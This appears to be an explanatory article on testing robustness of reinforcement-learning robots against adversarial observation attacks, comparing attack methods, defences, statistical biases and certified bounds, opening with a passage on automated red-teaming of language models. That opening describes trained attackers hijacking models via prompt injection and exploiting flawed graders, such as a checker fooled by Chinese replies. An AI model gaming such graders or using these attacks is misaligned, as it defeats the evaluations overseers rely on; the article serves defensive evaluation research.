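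GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but its weights had not been updated against that model. The retrained runner and the patched KataGo lost once new attackers had trained against them. The equivalent test here would be to train GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6.

The number of attacks used in retraining can also be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the variety of attacks as well as their success rate.

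### When the scorer is wrong

In Go or sumo, the rules determine who won. A classifier that judges text makes mistakes, and an attacker gets the same reward for fooling the classifier as for fooling the victim.

As the victim improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the replies a classifier flags. Suppose the classifier catches every harmful reply but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 10 per cent of the victim's replies are harmful, about 92 per cent of the flagged replies are real failures. If only 0.1 per cent are harmful, that share drops to about 9 per cent. Reinforcement learning can lower it further, since the attacker will repeat whatever kind of prompt triggers the false alarms.

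Missed harms are harder to notice than false alarms. If the classifier misses some type of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it and learns to do something else. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, which catches more failures but also produces more false alarms for people to check.

Programs that check a precise rule can also be wrong. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the victim had instructions not to use emojis or special symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous cases. They also had to reject prompts that already contained the harmful material and only asked for a translation, because the victim's answer would give the user nothing new.

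Nasr and colleagues found that automatic graders were open to the same kinds of manipulation as the victims, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. When OpenAI replayed a set of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but human inspection showed that the model had resisted that attack too.

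## Testing one defence against 2,328 trained attackers

Scoring a simulated robot doesn't require a fallible classifier, but a good return under attack could still mean either that the defence works or that the attacker was badly trained. To address this problem, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou trained 2,328 attackers against each defended robot in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026. They report that earlier evaluations used 30, 50 or 216.

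| Attack | Settings | Attackers | Simulator steps | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 0.37 billion | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 1.2 billion | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 2.6 billion | 935 |

The listed search ranges contain only 776 combinations of settings, each trained with three random seeds, although the main text describes every attacker as a different configuration. Each victim trained for 2 million steps, and its attackers together trained for about 2,000 times as many. The full test covered eight defences on three robots and took 33,168 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on one CPU.

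### The eight defences

All eight add a robustness term to PPO's objective. SA, taken from SA-PPO, penalises changes of action. Radial computes PPO's objective as if an attacker had made good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the error budget allows. WocaR favours actions that still lead to a high return under the worst attack. Two more defences add the SA penalty, one to Radial and the other to WocaR.

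The other three are new, and Andam and colleagues call them RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". They adjust the weight of the robustness term during training, as a Lagrange multiplier. In RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the developer chooses a tolerance $\eta$, which is the largest share of the return that an attack may remove:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{wc}}) \le \eta\, |J(\pi_k)|$$

Here $\pi_{\text{wc}}$ is the victim's behaviour under the worst attack within the budget, and $\pi_k$ is the victim before the update. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return never drop between updates.

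### How Robust Sarsa works

Sarsa estimates $Q(s, a)$, the long-term value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. Once the attacker has this estimate for the frozen victim, it searches at each step for the false reading $\hat{s}$ within the budget that minimises $Q(s, \pi_v(\hat{s}))$. This is the estimated value, in the true state $s$, of the action the victim takes when it sees $\hat{s}$.

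A network trained only to predict values can have spurious dips, where a tiny change of action appears disastrous but isn't. The search would head straight for them. Robust Sarsa therefore trains the network to minimise

$$\sum \left(r + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum \max_{\hat{a} \text{ near } a} \left(Q(s, \hat{a}) - Q(s, a)\right)^2$$

The first sum makes each estimate agree with the reward and the next estimate. The second penalises the network when a small change in action causes a large change in value. When the method's inventors left out the second sum, an undefended Hopper scored 2,757 points under attack instead of 779. But on an undefended Humanoid, the attack without it did more damage.

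The search follows gradients through the victim's network, so this is a white-box attack. It also ignores the effect of continuing the attack, because $Q$ is based on the victim receiving correct readings from the next step onwards. SA-RL and PA-AD learn to take that effect into account.

### The strongest attack changes with the victim

The table shows the returns of 11 of the 24 victims. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

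| Robot and defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, WocaR | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| HalfCheetah, Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4,818 | 4,831 |
| Hopper, SA | 3,555 | 1,363 | 1,129 | 1,141 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
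| Walker2d, SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Walker2d, WocaR and SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

Robust Sarsa was the strongest attack against 13 of the 24 victims, SA-RL against eight and PA-AD against three. In 11 cases fewer than 50 points separated the best two attacks, so the exact count means little. But Robust Sarsa used only 12 per cent of the computing time, while PA-AD used 68 per cent. PA-AD had beaten SA-RL on three of four undefended robots in its inventors' tests.

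These results also prove that many of the attackers were far from optimal. All three methods choose false readings from the same permitted set, so the best possible SA-RL attacker must do at least as much damage as any Robust Sarsa or PA-AD attacker, whose readings it could copy. On the Walker2d trained with RaC-Mono, the most damaging of SA-RL's 600 attempts left the victim with 3,108 points, while PA-AD left it with 1,603. A developer who relied on the SA-RL results would have overestimated the robot's worst-case score by a factor of nearly two.

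The choice of attack can also change how the defences rank. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial ranks second of eight under Robust Sarsa, but seventh when the defences are ranked by their lowest return across the three attacks.

Andam and colleagues conclude that a RaC method is the most robust on every robot, with RaC-SA best on HalfCheetah and RaC-Radial best on the other two. This ranking is less certain than their other finding, because RaC-Radial leads WocaR with SA by only 200 points on Walker2d. They also find that adding the SA penalty to Radial or WocaR raised the return under every attack, which looks solid because several of the gains exceed 3,000 points.

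### What counts as equal effort

Testers can compare attacks by giving each the same number of attempts, the same computing time or the same number of steps against the victim, but these are not equivalent. One PA-AD attacker took about 43 minutes of CPU time and one SA-RL attacker about 28. If PA-AD had been limited to SA-RL's total computing time, it could have had about 380 attackers instead of 1,296.

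Plotting the lowest return against the number of attackers would be more useful. The team could draw random groups of 30, 50 or 216 attackers from its 2,328 and record the lowest return in each group. If the curve levelled off well before 2,328, smaller tests would be adequate, and if it were still falling at that point, even this test would be too small. The paper gives only one figure per attack for each victim, so it doesn't show how much the extra attackers mattered.

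The attackers for each victim also needed over 4 billion of the victim's responses, which only someone with a copy of the victim could collect. The results therefore measure how weak the robot could be, not how easily someone without a copy could find the weakness.

### The same attack in different hands

Gleave and colleagues' attack in You Shall Not Pass won 86 per cent of episodes in the best of their five training runs, but 59.64 per cent in the re-run by Zheng and colleagues. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting the best run would fully explain the gap only if the standard deviation of win rates between runs were about 22 percentage points. That is possible, but differences in the code or training settings may also have contributed.

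Comparing numbers across papers can therefore mislead. Zheng and colleagues did not test the surrogate-based method of Wu, Guo and colleagues, partly because its published win rate of 60 per cent was barely above the 59 per cent they found for the original attack. But in Wu, Guo and colleagues' experiments, the original attack won only about half its episodes, so their method improved on it by about 10 percentage points.

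Zheng and colleagues trained both IMAP and SA-RL on a simple success signal, because an outside attacker wouldn't know the victim's own reward. This makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't test SA-RL as its inventors used it.

Both teams attacked the same 16 publicly released robots, so their results can be set side by side. The table shows six of them.

| Victim | SA-RL, original | SA-RL, re-run | Best IMAP bonus |
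|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary PPO | 636 | 80 | 80 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 1,076 | 1,826 | 1,282 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 2,908 | 3,927 | 3,072 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA (best version) | 5,058 | 4,170 | 4,202 |
| Ant, ordinary PPO | −872 | 351 | 188 |
| Ant, ATLA (best version) | 3,765 | 3,125 | 2,611 |

The simpler reward did not consistently weaken the attack. The re-run did more damage than the original to 10 of the 16 robots, but much less to the undefended Ant, perhaps because the simpler reward gives the attacker nothing extra for making a stopped robot run backwards.

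IMAP damages 15 of the 22 victims more than SA-RL does, but the number falls to 11 if the original figures are included and SA-RL's better published result is used wherever there are two. This comparison favours SA-RL, which gets two attempts and sometimes a more informative reward. Still, IMAP's advantage on these robots depends partly on who ran the baseline.

### Different robots under one label

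Researchers can only test a defence's robustness by attacking particular networks trained with it. Zheng and colleagues used released networks, while Andam and colleagues trained their own. Both ran SA-RL with the same error budgets. The table gives the return without an attack, then the return under SA-RL.

| Defence | Robot | Released network | Newly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Hopper | 3,705 → 1,826 | 3,555 → 1,129 |
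| SA | Walker2d | 4,487 → 3,927 | 6,129 → 401 |
| SA | HalfCheetah | 3,632 → 2,997 | 4,903 → 3,940 |
| Radial | Hopper | 3,740 → 1,622 | 3,487 → 888 |
| Radial | Walker2d | 5,251 → 4,376 | 3,114 → 792 |
| Radial | HalfCheetah | 4,724 → 1,654 | 4,054 → 4,037 |
| WocaR | Hopper | 3,616 → 1,850 | 3,317 → 761 |
| WocaR | Walker2d | 4,156 → 2,871 | 6,403 → 257 |
| WocaR | HalfCheetah | 6,032 → 4,257 | 5,666 → −89 |

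Seven of the nine newly trained networks ended with a lower return. The stronger search, with 600 SA-RL attackers trained against each network, may explain part of this, and the two teams also averaged their episodes differently. But a stronger search can't explain the Radial HalfCheetah result, where the released network lost 65 per cent of its return and the new one lost almost nothing. The two networks are very different victims, although a table of defences would list both as "Radial".

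The WocaR networks may also differ in their training objective. Andam and colleagues deliberately tested WocaR without the SA penalty, and it did badly. To separate the victim's effect from the attacker's, somebody would have to run the large set of attackers against the released networks.

### The lowest of many noisy scores

Reporting only the most damaging attacker introduces a bias. Returns vary from episode to episode, so an attacker's measured average depends partly on luck. The attacker with the lowest measured average was likely unusually lucky, so its true average is probably higher.

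Suppose $n$ attackers are equally strong, the standard deviation of returns is $\sigma$, and each attacker plays $m$ episodes. The lowest of the $n$ averages then falls below the true value by about

$$c_n \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 500 points, the bias is:

| Attackers | $c_n$ | 1,000 episodes each | 50 episodes each |
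|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.0 | 32 points | 144 points |
| 216 | 2.8 | 44 points | 196 points |
| 2,328 | 3.5 | 55 points | 246 points |

Adding attackers increases the bias slowly, while cutting the number of episodes per attacker increases it quickly. Andam and colleagues used 1,000 episodes per attacker, which keeps the bias modest, whereas earlier tests often used 50. The bias is also smaller if one attacker is much stronger than the rest, because luck then has little influence on which one scores highest.

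It still matters for close results. The Radial HalfCheetah scored 4,054 without an attack and 4,028 under the most damaging one, with a standard deviation of about 530. If all 2,328 attackers had been harmless, the lowest plain average would have been nearly 60 points below the unattacked score. The 26-point drop is therefore no evidence that any of them did damage.

To correct for this selection bias, the tester can choose the most damaging attacker, run it again on fresh episodes and report only the new average. The luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of the attacker's effect. For one victim, retesting the best attacker of each type would add 3,000 episodes to the 2.3 million already played. The paper doesn't describe such a retest or explain how the team picked the figure for each type of attack, although it was presumably the lowest.

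### Falls that an average can hide

Andam and colleagues also report returns as the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of a few unusual episodes, but those may be the ones that matter in a safety test.

Suppose an attack makes a robot fall immediately in a fifth of its episodes, for a return of 0, and leaves it with a return of 5,000 in the others. The ordinary average is 4,000, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of episodes, including every fall, so it is 5,000, as if the attack had done nothing.

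The RaC-Radial Walker2d has an interquartile mean of 4,849 under Robust Sarsa and a standard deviation of 2,002, so it may well fall in a sizeable minority of episodes. The Walker2d trained with WocaR and SA scores somewhat lower, but its standard deviation is only 181 under SA-RL and 149 under PA-AD. The second agent might be the more robust of the two by the ordinary average or the share of falls, and publishing those two numbers would settle the question.

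### Choosing the victim with the same test

To choose which victim to report, the team first kept the trained robots that performed well without an attack, then discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. It ran the full test on the rest and reported the robot that performed best under attack.

This biases the results upwards, while choosing the worst-case attacker biases them downwards, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Running new episodes doesn't remove the upward bias. A robot may have come first because the attackers trained against it happened to learn badly, and those attackers will still be bad in new episodes. The tester has to choose the victim first, then train new attackers against it from different random seeds.

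The selection may also have favoured some defences. For RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, the team tried three tolerances on each robot, and the main results always use the version with the highest return under Robust Sarsa. On HalfCheetah, this picked the RaC-Radial robot that later lost much more to SA-RL. If the team tried every combination in its search ranges, RaC-SA had about six times as many chances to produce a robust robot as plain SA did.

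SA-RL's inventors instead trained 21 victims with identical settings and reported the one with median robustness. The median suits a developer who will train one robot and use it, while the best of many suits one with enough compute to attack every candidate. The 33,168 CPU-hours exclude the attacks used to choose the victims, so picking the best of many takes even more compute than that figure suggests.

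### When budgets are equal only on paper

All three attacks in the study may change each reading by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, so their budgets match. The budget applies to normalised readings, and if each victim's readings are normalised by how much they varied in its own training, the same $\varepsilon$ can allow different physical errors, which makes victims harder to compare. A budget of 0.15 would allow an error of 0.3 radians per second in a joint velocity with a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, and 0.6 if a more energetic gait doubled that standard deviation.

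If attackers can choose when to strike, a tester also has to compare them at the same number of strikes, which the StarCraft experiments didn't always do. Choosing the best penalty for each number of strikes brings back the selection bias, so the tester again has to evaluate the chosen attackers on fresh episodes.

### Bounds that no attacker can break

Another attacker might succeed no matter how many fail. The RaC tolerance does not rule this out, because it is a training target and not a guarantee. The underlying theory bounds the loss, but the practical algorithm drops some terms and estimates others from recent data. Five of the six robots trained with a tolerance lost a larger share of their return than it allowed. The RaC-SA Walker2d, for example, had a tolerance of 10 per cent and lost 33 per cent.

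A *certified lower bound* is a number that the victim's expected return provably stays above under every attack within a stated budget. It is easiest to prove when no such attack can change the victim's actions. The paper that introduced Robust Sarsa proves this for a trained Pong player on every frame it met, for pixel errors of up to 1/255, so the player's perfect score was certain. In RoadRunner, the same method could certify only 47.5 per cent of the actions. A walking robot doesn't fit this easy case because its joint forces nearly always change a little when its readings do, and small changes can add up to a fall.

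*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews methods that bound the return of a whole episode. Several use *smoothing*, in which the victim adds Gaussian noise to each reading before acting. An attacker can still shift the readings, but if the shift is small compared with the noise, the victim's network receives almost the same range of inputs as it would without the attack.

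Let $\sigma$ now be the standard deviation of this noise, and let $\varepsilon$ limit the Euclidean size of all the errors in an episode taken together. If the smoothed victim reaches some return in a share $p$ of its episodes without an attack, then under any attack within the budget it reaches that return in a share of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the victim scores at least 4,000 points in 90 per cent of episodes. If $\varepsilon = \sigma$, it is certain to do so in at least 61 per cent of episodes under attack. If $\varepsilon = 2\sigma$, the guarantee drops to 24 per cent.

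An attacker that acts at every step quickly uses up a budget set for the whole episode. Shifting all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings by 0.15 for 1,000 steps adds a total error of $0.15\sqrt{17 \times 1{,}000} \approx 19.6$. To get the 61 per cent guarantee against this attack, the victim would need noise nearly 20 times as large as the normal variation in its readings, and no robot could walk with that much noise. The same attack on a single step adds a total error of only about 0.6. These bounds are therefore much better suited to attackers that act rarely than to the ones in the 2026 test.

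The guarantee also covers only the smoothed victim, which may perform worse than the original because of the noise. The tester estimates $p$ from a finite number of episodes, so the bound holds with high confidence, not certainty. The proof doesn't cover attackers that push the robot or exceed the error budget.

Most certificates concern the expected return, which can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues instead bound

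$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right]$$

where $X$ is the return and $\beta$ is negative, so that variation counts against the victim. Take $\beta = -0.0002$ and the robot that falls in a fifth of its episodes. Its average is 4,000, but by this measure it scores about 3,520, less than a robot that reliably earns 3,800. Training the victim to avoid risk generally raised the certified bounds, especially for large budgets, until too much caution lowered them again.

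For a given victim and budget, the worst-case return lies between the certified bound and the return under the strongest known attacker. If the two are far apart, either the proof is loose or the attackers are weak, and only a tighter proof or a better attacker can show which.
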